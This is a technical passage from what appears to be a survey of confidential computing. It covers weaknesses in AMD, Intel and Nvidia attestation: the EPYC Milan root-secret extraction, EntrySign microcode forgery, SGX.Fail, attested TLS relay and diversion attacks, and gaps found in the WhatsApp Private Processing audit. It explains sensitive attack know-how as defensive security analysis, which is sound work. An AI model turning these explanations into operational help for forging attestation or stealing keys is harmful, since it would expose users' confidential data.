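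The boot ROM, permanent code that runs first on the secure processor, does this hashing before any replaceable firmware starts. It passes on only the result and blocks further reads of the root until the next power cycle. An attacker who takes over version 7 can therefore sign only as version 7 or older, so a client that demands version 10 rejects the report. AMD wanted newer firmware to compute older keys so that a guest can recover secrets it locked before an update.

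On the first SEV-SNP chips, three replaceable layers have version numbers: the secure processor's bootloader, its SEV firmware and the main cores' microcode. The chip runs through a chain for each layer in turn. Between two layers it applies an extra hash, with eight zero bytes placed in front of the input:

start of next chain = *H*(eight zero bytes, *s*(*v*))

Without the zero bytes between the chains, only the total number of hashes would matter. Bootloader 10 with SEV firmware 7 would need 245 + 248 = 493 hashes, and bootloader 7 with SEV firmware 10 would need 248 + 245, also 493, so two different systems would have the same key. The SEV firmware turns the final secret into the signing key.

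The scheme is weak because the firmware's signer chooses the version number. Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021) exploited this with physical access in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*. By briefly lowering the voltage while the boot ROM was checking a public key, they made it accept their own firmware, which they had labelled version 255. The ROM then gave this firmware the root secret, from which they derived the keys for every version on a Zen 3 chip. Preparation took less than four hours, and a successful fault then took 46.5 minutes on average. They suggested hashing the firmware's contents into the secret instead of its version number, so that an attacker's firmware would get a secret useless for deriving any other firmware's keys. But then every update would change the key, even one that fixed no security problem, and newer firmware could no longer compute older keys.

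### The attack on EPYC Milan

Milan is AMD's name for the EPYC 7003 series, the Zen 3 server processors that first supported SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin extracted Milan's root secret entirely in software (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, May 2026). The attacker needs administrator control of the host and the ability to rewrite the flash chip that stores the BIOS and the secure processor's firmware. The attacker can rewrite the chip through a server's remote-management controller, without opening the case.

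The first part of the attack uses a flaw that AMD listed in 2021 without technical details. AMD encrypted some of Milan's early firmware and signed the encrypted bytes. If an attacker changed the decryption key, the same bytes decrypted to a different program and the signature stayed valid. AMD had protected the decryption key with a secret shared by every Milan chip, so anyone who got the secret from one chip could bypass the protection on all of them. Shen and Qin used the flaw to run their own code on the secure processor.

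In 2021, AMD responded by stopping shipments of encrypted firmware and raising the bootloader's version number. AMD cannot change the boot ROM, which will still load the old firmware but then passes on only the secret for the lowest version. So far the versioned key works as intended, because the attacker controls the secure processor but can sign only reports that a careful client would reject.

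The second part removes that limit. Shen and Qin confirmed that AMD's block on reading the root after start-up works, but they found that firmware could still write to the fuses. They used this write access to learn the root in two ways. The first installs a new public key for checking firmware, so that the chip accepts the attacker's firmware with a version label of 255. The second deduces the root from how changes to the fuses affect the chip's derived keys. Either method lets the attacker forge reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has yet to release.

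A firmware update cannot undo the theft. Suppose AMD releases a fix as version 30. A genuine chip hashes its root secret 225 times to get the new secret, and a thief who has the root can do the same on a laptop. AMD's server will supply the matching certificate to anyone who asks. The root cannot be replaced because it is stored in fuses, so a client cannot tell a repaired Milan machine from a forgery. Both methods permanently alter fuses, so someone inspecting the chip might find traces, but a remote verifier receives only a valid signature.

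AMD's notice *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first part as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and says it is impossible on modern firmware. The notice does not mention the fuses, but AMD told the researchers that its internal expert saw no need to act on them because the attacker must first exploit the older flaw. This reasoning is sound only if the attacker cannot reinstall the old firmware. On Milan, the host can reinstall it, and the host is an attacker that confidential computing is supposed to protect against.

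Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which stops the first part of the attack, so an attacker would need another way to run code on the secure processor. One may exist for attackers with physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes such a problem and lists fixes from December 2025 for both Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers, though AMD considers that attack outside its threat model. Nobody has shown whether the fuses on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips accept writes.

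According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, a researcher named Ermolov extracted an SGX root key called the Global Wrapping Key from an Intel Gemini Lake processor in March 2026. Intel cannot patch this either, because the key is built into the chip's fuses. Gemini Lake is a family of low-power consumer chips, so the result does not show that the root keys of TDX servers are exposed.

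### EntrySign: a public example key

Microcode, the last layer in AMD's chain, also had a weakness. Processors accept a microcode update only if AMD has signed it. As is standard for signatures, AMD signs a short hash of the update, which is safe only if nobody can find another update with the same hash.

AMD used CMAC for this hash. CMAC is designed for two parties who share a secret key and want to detect changes to their messages. Anyone who has the key can alter a message and then adjust another part of it so that the hash stays the same. Every AMD processor had to contain the key in order to check updates, so extracting it from one would have been enough to attack the others. Google's researchers, quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), found that the key in an old Zen 1 chip was an example printed in a publication of NIST, the US standards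 agency, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. They used the key to forge public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's, and wrote microcode that it also accepted.

The attack, which Google named EntrySign, requires only administrator rights on the host. Malicious microcode controls how the main cores carry out instructions, so it can break the secrecy and integrity of a CVM. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December. In January 2025, Asus mentioned the patch on a public download page, and Google and AMD disclosed the flaw on 3 February. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products in April.

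AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a proper hash function. The secure processor installs the new check before the main cores can load any microcode, so a hostile host cannot load its own version first. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that operating-system updates cannot fully solve the problem and that owners need a new BIOS. The host controls the BIOS, but AMD says a guest can confirm the fix through its attestation report. EntrySign did not expose the root secret, so raising the version number was enough to distinguish repaired machines from vulnerable ones, a remedy that Milan's owners do not have.

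### SGX.Fail: vulnerable machines that still passed

Version numbers protect a client only if someone rejects outdated versions. For SGX, Intel's attestation service rated each machine, and many applications relied on the rating. When Intel fixes a flaw in the trusted computing base (TCB), it has to get new microcode to owners and then lower the rating of machines that lack it, a process it calls TCB recovery.

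Intel took months to reject machines left unpatched against the ÆPIC Leak flaw, which let a host read enclave data, including attestation keys. Researchers told Intel about the flaw in December 2021 and published it, with attack code, on 9 August 2022. Two months later, Intel's service still rated unpatched machines as "TRUSTED". *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a website by van Schaik and colleagues, explains that Intel may delay rejection to give manufacturers time to update their machines. Intel had planned to reject them by March 2023. After the team complained, it moved the date for some machines to 29 November 2022, 112 days after publication, but left some popular servers and desktops until January.

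The team used this gap against Secret Network, the blockchain that TEE.fail later attacked through the memory bus. They bought a vulnerable server and registered it as an ordinary member. Intel's service approved it, the network sent its master secret to the server's enclave, and the team extracted it. Secret Network's developers stopped all new registrations on 4 October 2022 by revoking their own access to Intel's service. A month later they readmitted processor types that did not have the flaw. They could not restore the secrecy of past transactions, because anyone who has the master secret can decrypt them from the public ledger.

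Part of the delay comes from the way fixes reach machines. Intel cannot trust a hostile operating system to install them, so it sends SGX microcode through BIOS updates from motherboard makers. Van Schaik and colleagues analysed about 173,000 microcode updates in BIOS files from six makers. The typical maker took 52 days after disclosure to cover half its products, while HP took 25 and Lenovo 125. These figures exclude products that never got a fix. Owners then have to install the update themselves. The maker of PowerDVD, a film player, chose not to require users to install it, so the Foreshadow attack still worked on PowerDVD four years after the attack was published.

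Keeping flaws secret before disclosure adds to the exposure. Flashbots notes that the public learned of Downfall, an Intel flaw with similar effects on a larger range of processors, after an embargo of nearly 12 months. A good rating from the vendor therefore means only that the vendor has not started to reject the machine, even though the vendor may have known of a serious flaw for a year. A verifier can set a stricter minimum version than the vendor's, but only for flaws it has heard about.

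### Revoking and reissuing keys

If the flaw exposed only a key that depends on the firmware version, the vendor can issue a new one to patched machines, as Intel did after Foreshadow. If an attacker has stolen a particular chip's key, the vendor has to get clients to reject that chip, and neither company's system was built to do this easily.

AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates. Such lists identify a certificate by its serial number, but AMD's specification gives every chip certificate the serial number zero. The list can therefore revoke the certificate of a whole processor family, but not that of a single chip. AMD creates chip certificates on request, so it could refuse to issue more for a stolen identity. But existing copies stay valid for seven years, and a thief would probably have saved one. In practice, the verifier has to keep its own list of banned chips or accept only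 chips on an approved list.

A verifier can reject all Milan chips by no longer trusting Milan's root certificate. It can still accept newer chips, because AMD uses a separate root certificate for each processor family. This is the only complete defense against the root-secret attack, but it makes every Milan server useless for attestation, including those that nobody has attacked.

Under Intel's group signature scheme, a machine had to prove that its key was not any of the revoked keys in its group, so attestation took longer as more keys were revoked. Van Schaik and colleagues estimated that an attacker could publish the keys of about 720,000 machines in one group for $36 million, or $50 per machine, and that revoking them would make each attestation in the group take about an hour. Intel would have had to choose between leaving stolen keys valid and making the service almost unusable for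 honest owners.

A thief may also wait before using a key. In a question on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod raises the case of a second-hand processor whose previous owner extracted its certification key months before selling it. Locking the machine in a secure building after the sale would not stop the previous owner from using the copied key. A buyer who depends on attestation therefore needs to know where a chip has been since it left the factory.

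### What no update can replace

Even if no key ever leaked from a chip, the client would still have to trust the vendor's certificate authority, which certifies each chip's key. Whoever controls the intermediate key in AMD's certificate chain can certify an attestation key for a chip that does not exist. Asad and colleagues therefore count AMD's key distribution service, which supplies the certificates, among the things a customer must trust.

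AMD's service probably has even more power than that. Anyone can send it a chip's identity and a set of version numbers and get back a certificate containing the matching public key. The chip takes no part in this exchange, and nobody can compute the public key without the chip's secret. AMD therefore most likely keeps a copy of the secret for every chip it has sold. If so, an intruder in the system that holds those secrets, or a government able to compel AMD to help, could sign reports in the name of any real chip. Checking reports against a list of expected chip identities would not catch these forgeries.

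A large enough quantum computer would break the signature schemes behind AMD's and Intel's attestation. AMD's root and intermediate keys use RSA with 4,096-bit keys, and its attestation keys use ECDSA on a 384-bit curve. Intel's current attestation also relies on ECDSA. NIST published its first quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, and the US government aims to move its own systems to such schemes by 2035. AMD's specification of January 2025 includes no quantum-resistant scheme for attestation and no date for adopting one. AMD's root certificates last 25 years.

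AMD's hash chain does not depend on RSA or ECDSA, and quantum computers weaken hash functions much less than they weaken those two algorithms. Replaceable firmware turns the final secret into an ECDSA key, so AMD could in principle issue an update that derives a quantum-resistant key from the same secret. The report would need a new format, because signatures under NIST's main quantum-resistant standard take up about 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes and today's whole report is about one kilobyte.

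The boot ROM is harder to fix. On Milan, it checks the firmware's RSA signature with AMD's public key, whose fingerprint is permanently part of the chip. Someone who could forge that signature could load firmware labelled version 255 and receive the root, which Buhren, Jacob and colleagues obtained by using a voltage drop. A quantum-resistant attestation key would then offer no protection, because the attacker could derive it from the root. Fixing this requires a new chip whose boot ROM checks firmware with a different scheme.

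Designers of chips for AI agreements could build in the same problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Petrie's proposal to scatter thousands of small licence-checking blocks across an AI chip. Each block would have ECDSA circuits and store public keys in read-only memory, so neither the scheme nor the keys could change after manufacture. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. Chips designed from 2026 would thus reach wide use between about 2032 and 2034, and they would still depend on ECDSA, which officials were already asking people to move away from when the design work began.

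## Gaps in attestation protocols and in what is measured

An attacker with a stolen key can forge an attestation report, but a genuine report from sound hardware can also mislead a client. It may describe a different machine from the one the client is connected to, or omit something that changes how the measured program behaves. Reviewers have found both problems in real products since 2025.

### Tying a report to a connection

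Most internet connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The client picks a secret number *x* and sends *g*ˣ, and the server picks *y* and sends *g*ʸ. Both sides can then compute *g*ˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot, and they derive the connection's encryption keys from it. Because this exchange does not show the client who is at the other end, the server also sends a certificate containing a public key and signs the messages so far with the matching private key.

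Attested TLS adds an attestation report to TLS. In the version called intra-handshake attestation, the TEE creates a key pair during connection setup and places the report in its certificate. As in an ordinary attestation, the report commits to the public key and the client's random number. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), an early design for SGX, warned that without a link between the report and the key, a compromised machine could pass off another machine's report as its own.

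The link holds only while the private key stays inside the TEE. Suppose an attacker sits between the client and the TEE, as the host does, and can extract that key. The attack then goes as follows, where *N* is the client's random number and *P* is the TEE's public key:

| Step | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client | Attacker | *N* and *g*ˣ, meant for the TEE |
| 2 | Attacker | TEE | The same *N*, with the attacker's own value in place of *g*ˣ |
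| 3 | TEE | Attacker | A certificate with *P* and a genuine report containing the hash of *P* and *N* |
| 4 | Attacker | Client | The TEE's certificate and report, with the attacker's own value in place of *g*ʸ |
| 5 | Attacker | Client | A signature on these messages, made with the stolen private key |
| 6 | Client | Attacker | Confidential data, encrypted with keys that the attacker also has |

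The client's checks all succeed because the report is new, the measurement is right and the public key matches. But the TEE issued the report for the connection in steps 2 and 3, and the client is using a different connection. The report proves that the right software created *P*, but not that this software is the one now using *P*. As Sakurai notes, the attacker can read both connections unnoticed, so the service may seem to work normally.

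### Seven bindings that fail

In 2026 Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a formal analysis of this problem. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) presented it in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes TLS. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They wanted to guarantee that if a client accepts a report on a connection with secret *a*, and the TEE issued that report for a connection with secret *b*, then *a* = *b*. The attack above violates this property because the two secrets differ.

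They tested seven values that a TEE could put in the report to tie it to the connection:

| Value in the report | Used by |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's Private Processing, earlier design |
| Separate random number for attestation | – |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | – |
| Server's public key | – |
| Attestation number and early exporter | – |
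| Attestation number and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation number, public key and early exporter | An early IETF draft |

None of the seven stopped the relay. Including only the random number in the report is the weakest option, because the attacker can pass the number to a genuine TEE, collect the report and present it with their own key pair, without stealing a key. If the report includes the TEE's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key.

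The researchers trace the failure to the order of steps in the handshake. They distinguish three levels of binding: to the shared secret *g*ˣʸ, to the key that protects the client's part of the handshake, and to the key that protects the client's data. Each level implies the previous one. The data key depends on every message up to the end of the server's part of the handshake, but the server must send its certificate earlier, so a report inside the certificate cannot be bound to the data key. The researchers' repair, which changes the message that carries the server's signature, reaches only the second level.

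### How serious the relay is

The public vulnerability catalogue entry for this flaw, CVE-2026-33697, concerns Cocos AI, a system that lets several parties compute on pooled data inside a CVM. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX. Its severity score is 7.5 out of 10.

In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, the makers of Cocos AI, concede that their binding reaches none of the three levels and that its security depends entirely on the private key staying secret. They also point out that an attacker must first break the TEE's memory isolation. Cocos AI creates a new key pair for each connection, so the attacker must extract the key before the client times out.

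That condition is hard to meet, but there are several ways to do it. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a CVM, and SKYFALL exposes registers through which keys pass. An attacker might also guess a key that the software generated badly. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors supply poorly random numbers while signalling success. Nobody has shown that this flaw led to a guessable key in an attested TLS product.

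The formal analysis by Sardar and colleagues shows that, in a design that includes the public key, attestation gives the client no further protection once the private key leaks. The severity scores they compare cannot support their broader conclusion that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are 7.5 for their flaw, 5.9 for Fabricked, 5.3 for BadRAM and none for TEE.fail. TEE.fail has no score because the vendors exclude physical attacks, even though it lets an attacker forge any SGX or TDX report. The relay also works against a design that includes the public key only after another attack has exposed the private key.

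Some later flaws in these products were more basic. In August 2026, Cocos AI's developers published two more advisories, each with a severity score of 9.1. One described an SEV-SNP check that could accept a report with an empty data field, so nothing tied the report to any connection.

### The vendors' fixes and the IETF

The researchers told the first vendor in October 2025, and responses came over the following year. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its prototype in July 2026. Privasys, which makes software for running programs in TEEs, published its first advisories on 3 September and moved two of its libraries to post-handshake attestation the next day. Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July, but in September Sardar and colleagues still listed its product Contrast as vulnerable, along with Meta's system. Meta's October white paper describes the same combination of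 key and random number, placed inside the certificate.

In post-handshake attestation, the client and server exchange the report after they finish setting up the connection. The data key exists by then, so the TEE can include in the report a value derived from the connection's secrets. Because the connection is already open, the client must hold back its confidential data until it has checked the report.

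An IETF working group called SEAT is developing a standard. One proposal performs attestation after the handshake, and another performs it during the handshake and renews it in a later round. Sardar and colleagues object that the first round remains open to relay attacks, and that if the second round is secure, the first only adds complexity. Sardar co-wrote the post-handshake proposal and so has a stake in the outcome, but the ProVerif models are public and other IETF participants have reproduced the results. An older intra-handshake draft was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026.

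Steve Van Lare of Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, proposes in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that a client first attest each TEE, then give it a shared secret, and build the connection from that secret. A machine that never passed attestation would lack the secret and could not connect. This order avoids the timing problem, but the client still has to deliver the secret. If it encrypts the secret to a public key in the report, someone who has stolen the private key can read it. Van Lare also claims that the method makes it impossible to divert a client to another location, which is true only if the machine at that location cannot pass attestation.

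### The same software on the wrong machine

An attacker can buy a genuine TDX server, load the same software as the intended service and redirect the client's connection there. The measurement is identical and the connection ends inside a genuine TEE, so even perfectly binding the attestation to the connection would not help. Researchers call this a diversion attack, though press reports often use the term for relays as well.

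*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), analyzes this attack. In a talk at FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, the researchers explained that designs that drop the ordinary web certificate no longer authenticate the server's name, and the measurement does not contain the name either. The client therefore learns what is running but not whose machine it is on.

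Diverting traffic to an uncompromised machine would do little harm. Sakurai observes that diversion becomes a threat when the attacker can physically attack the destination machine, for instance with an interposer. Contrast was vulnerable to this because it accepted any valid report with the expected measurements and firmware versions, whichever machine produced it, according to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026). An attacker who could intercept the traffic and had compromised any one TEE machine could impersonate a Contrast service.

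Restoring the web certificate does not solve the problem by itself. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid certificate and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. For example, a host might keep the certificate's key outside the TEE. A list of approved chips helps, as it does against stolen keys, but the client has to get the list from someone it trusts. Separate proof of the machine's owner or location would also help.

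### What the measurement leaves out

Anything a program reads that the launch measurement does not cover can alter its behaviour without changing the hash.

WhatsApp's Private Processing shows how easily these gaps arise. The service lets users ask an AI model to summarize their messages on Meta's servers, inside CVMs that are supposed to keep the text from Meta. It uses SEV-SNP and Nvidia GPUs. Meta hired two security firms to examine it before launch. The report from one of them, Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 problems from a 12-week review, eight of them high severity.

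One problem was that the CVM read environment variables from a file after the hardware had taken the measurement. These variables are named settings that an operating system passes to programs, and on Linux one of them makes programs load an extra library when they start. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a malicious insider at Meta could have used that variable to run code that copied every message to another server, while attestation continued to succeed. Meta now restricts the characters that these variables may contain and rejects dangerous variables by name.

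The ACPI tables, in which the host describes the machine's hardware to the guest's operating system, were also missing from the measurement. A hostile hypervisor could describe a fake device that needed access to protected memory, and the guest would grant it. The host could then read messages or keys. The hardware's access checks didn't block this because the guest itself had opened the memory. Meta wrote a custom bootloader that verifies the tables, and says it based its current start-up code on code from Google's Oak project.

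#### Checks that the client got wrong

The WhatsApp app required a minimum firmware version, but it read the version number from the attestation report. The secure processor's firmware writes that number, so an attacker who had taken over an old version could claim to be running the newest. Meta's app now reads the version from the AMD-signed certificate for the attestation key. This does not stop an attacker who has extracted a Milan chip's root secret.

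The reports also contained no random number from the client, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could save its report and TLS keys, then use them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta added the client's TLS random number to each report, which stopped attackers from replaying old reports but not from relaying new ones. Trail of Bits did not find the relay attack, and Miladinovic and colleagues attribute this to the review not using formal methods. In its 2026 account, Trail of Bits recommends attesting a value derived from the handshake, as in the IETF's post-handshake work.

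heise online's *Writing Help* reports that the service would originally have accepted any SEV-SNP processor, including one that an attacker had compromised elsewhere. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorized hosts. The second firm, NCC Group, found unneeded network interfaces in the CVMs, through which a compromised host could have extracted data.

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems Trail of Bits found and partly fixed four. It left eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons for each. None of the problems described here was a fault in AMD's hardware. Trail of Bits expects other TEE services to have the same problems, and says that tests with hostile input would have caught many of them.

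#### Code that arrives after launch

Large services load much of their software after the CVM has started, since they update it often. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last revised in October 2026, describes a chain of checks that extends the launch measurement to this software:

1. The secure processor measures the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's settings and a small start-up file system.
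2. The start-up file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks it.
3. The main file system contains an attestation agent, which checks each application package before it runs.
4. The agent adds evidence about those packages to every report it sends to a client.

Each measurement covers the code that makes the next one, so a mistake in one makes all the later ones unreliable. In August 2026, Contrast's developers found such a mistake in the policies that their software generates, which did not detect every substituted program image. Sardar and colleagues list its severity as between 9 and 10.

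### What makes a hash meaningful

Even a complete measurement is only a number, so the client needs a way to tell which software it represents. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an article on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, argues that the infrastructure for verifying measurements of a machine's start-up is not as widespread as the hardware that makes them, which is now everywhere.

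When an operator publishes its source code, reviewers can look for back doors, but they cannot tell from the code alone whether the running program was built from it. A reproducible build lets them check, because anyone who compiles the source with the specified tools gets exactly the same bytes, and therefore the same hash. Developers have to remove every accidental difference between builds, such as timestamps, file order and folder names on the build machine. Without reproducibility, researchers can still hash a published program and compare the hash with the measurement, but they have to work out what the program does from machine code. Trail of Bits says Meta has made progress towards reproducible CVM images but has found full reproducibility difficult.

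The operator could still build two versions of the software, publish the safe one and serve a doctored one to a single target. This works if the operator also tells each client which hash to expect. A transparency log prevents this from being done secretly by recording every approved hash in a public, append-only list. The client refuses any measurement that is not in the log, so the operator cannot use a doctored version without leaving a record. Malicious software can still be added to the log, but outsiders then have a chance to find it, perhaps after it has handled users' data.

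Cloudflare keeps the transparency log for WhatsApp. Many such logs use a Merkle tree, in which one hash commits to the whole history, so outsiders can detect whether an entry has been removed or altered. According to a footnote in Meta's white paper, Cloudflare's log is a simple list without such a tree. Users therefore depend more on Cloudflare to show everyone the same entries.

Meta promises to release the logged programs to "eligible researchers", sometimes after a delay of about 90 days for security fixes. It keeps the AI models and system prompts private. Researchers can see from the log that Meta has changed a prompt, but they cannot see what instructions the new one contains for handling a user's messages.

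Logged software may later turn out to have a flaw, but its hash will still match the log. Meta therefore makes log entries expire, within weeks for CVM images and within months for models. It also publishes a list of revoked software every three hours. A host that controlled the CVM's clock could make an expired version look current, so the CVM gets the time from an authenticated server at start-up and then counts forward with a processor timer that the hypervisor cannot change. The WhatsApp app contains minimum firmware version numbers and rejects anything older.

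Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, uses the same approach on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the software images of its production servers and records their measurements in a transparency log. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements appear in the log. Researchers can run the images in a virtual environment on a Mac and read the source code of some security-critical components, so they can check much of what the software does. But Apple also designs the chips and certifies their keys, so no separate manufacturer vouches for the hardware that produces the measurements.

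## Confidential computing on GPUs

Most of the computation in large AI models runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor and have their own memory. A CVM's protection ends at the edge of the processor package, so a CVM that sends a prompt or a model's weights to an ordinary GPU exposes them to the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. The first is to use an accelerator with its own TEE. The second is to attach an ordinary accelerator to the CVM as an extension of it, but such a device doesn't sign a report, so a verifier must rely on the CPU's report alone.

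Nvidia built a TEE into its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. The GPU's TEE works only with a CVM on an Intel or AMD processor. The host assigns the whole GPU to the CVM, and a driver inside the CVM controls it.

### How the CVM checks the GPU

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how attestation works on the H100. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, permanent code checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware. The GPU then derives its attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of that firmware, so different firmware gets a different key. After their voltage attack, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues had suggested a similar way of deriving keys to AMD. But the H100's identity key also signs the certificate for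 the attestation key, so a thief who extracted the identity key could certify attestation keys for firmware that never ran.

Before any program can use the GPU, the two sides go through these steps:

1. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its control registers.
2. The driver in the CVM and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, 32 of them for the engines that copy data.
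3. Software in the CVM collects the GPU's certificates, substitutes its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked.
4. It verifies the GPU's signed report and compares the measurements with the expected values, which come in signed files from another Nvidia service.
5. If everything matches, the user can declare the GPU ready.

Because the software checks each certificate separately, Nvidia should be able to revoke a single GPU, whereas AMD's revocation list can't revoke a single processor. The customer depends on Nvidia for the chip, its certificate and the list of correct measurements. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that the GPU check might fail because one measurement doesn't match the list, and says that Google and Nvidia are working on a fix. A customer can't easily tell this failure from one caused by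 an attack.

### Which paths are encrypted

Data travels between the CPU and GPU over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in devices. The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can also read. The GPU copies the data from there, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory. Results return the same way.

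This encryption is stronger than the encryption on the memory bus. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, it uses AES-GCM with a value that changes for every message. In simplified form, the sender encrypts message number *i* like this:

*C* = *P* ⊕ *S*(*K*, *i*)

*P* is the data, *K* is the session key, and *S* is a stream of random-looking bits that AES generates from *K* and the message number. Because the message number changes, the same data produces a different ciphertext each time, so an attacker cannot build a dictionary of ciphertexts. The sender also adds an authentication tag. If the host records message 7 and delivers it again when the receiver expects message 8, the receiver checks the tag using its own count, finds that it doesn't match, and rejects the message.

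A link can ensure freshness with little overhead because messages arrive in order, so each end needs only one counter instead of the tree of counters that Intel's original SGX used for memory.

| Path | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, through staging buffers; direct encrypted access planned |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
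| GPU's on-package memory | Not encrypted | Unconfirmed |

NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs running it use NVLink to exchange intermediate results, which depend on the user's prompt. On Hopper, Nvidia supports a mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the switches between them, to one CVM, but NVLink traffic in this mode is unencrypted. Someone who can tap the links or switches may therefore be able to read or alter the traffic without attacking the GPUs themselves. Gu and colleagues, citing an Nvidia presentation, say Nvidia left the traffic unencrypted for performance reasons.

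Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic with a modest loss of performance. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same machine with and without protection. With protection, a large model answered requests about 1.5% more slowly on four B200 GPUs and about 3% more slowly on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower, which they attribute entirely to encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Badly configured software lost 30 to 40% of its performance.

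Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's GPUs encrypt their on-package memory, the stacks of fast memory inside the GPU's package. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves this memory unencrypted and that Blackwell's B100 encrypts it. Nvidia's paper refers in passing to keys for encrypting and decrypting GPU memory, but it does not say whether data stays encrypted in the on-package memory or whether Hopper and Blackwell differ. Asad and Grunseid describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, but memory is not among the encrypted paths whose overhead they measured. A buyer who needs this memory to be encrypted should get written confirmation from Nvidia.

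Nvidia also plans to replace the staging buffers. Using the TDISP and IDE standards, a Blackwell GPU could read the CVM's private memory directly over an encrypted link if the CPU, firmware and drivers support it. Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but the B200 machine that Asad and Grunseid tested still used staging buffers. Direct access is faster but requires more trust. On Intel machines, the GPU must be included in the CVM's trusted computing base (TCB), so a compromised GPU could reach private data that it can't access when staging buffers are used.

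### Why a false CPU report undermines a sound GPU

A remote verifier needs evidence about both chips. Intel describes a joint check in the documentation for Trust Authority, its attestation service. The service receives separate TDX and GPU reports, verifies the TDX report itself, and forwards the GPU report to Nvidia's verification service, which returns a signed result. Intel's service checks Nvidia's signature and includes that result in its own. The verifier can then decide whether to release its secrets.

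The CPU's and GPU's reports can both be genuine without coming from the same machine. The Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that Nvidia's reports are not bound to a particular virtual machine. The link between the two reports is the software in the CVM, which exchanged keys with the GPU and checked its report. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for proving properties of AI models, likewise has the CVM check the GPU before trusting it. The verifier trusts the CVM's software only because the CPU's report contains the right measurement.

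An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can therefore run a model with no protection and submit a report from a GPU elsewhere, as Chuang and colleagues did with TEE.fail. On TDX, the attacker could also connect a genuine GPU, in confidential mode, to a doctored CVM and use DDRop to forge the CVM's measurement. The GPU would encrypt all its traffic correctly, but the doctored software would hold the keys. Gu and colleagues write that any compromise of the CVM effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

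Designers are trying to tie the CPU and GPU reports together. A 2026 draft submitted to the IETF defines a combined result for TDX machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, so that a verifier can confirm the parts are cryptographically bound. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* tells operators to expect a refusal when the CPU and GPU evidence do not match. These measures give the verifier better evidence that two uncompromised chips are working together, but they do little against a forged CPU report, because the attacker's software would take part in the binding and could make the evidence match.

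In its August 2025 paper, Nvidia aims to prevent interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code. The GPU's own encryption covers PCIe, but Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD to protect DDR memory, and both exclude interposer attacks from their threat models. Two months later, TEE.fail showed that a DDR interposer could leak data.

### What outsiders could inspect on the H100

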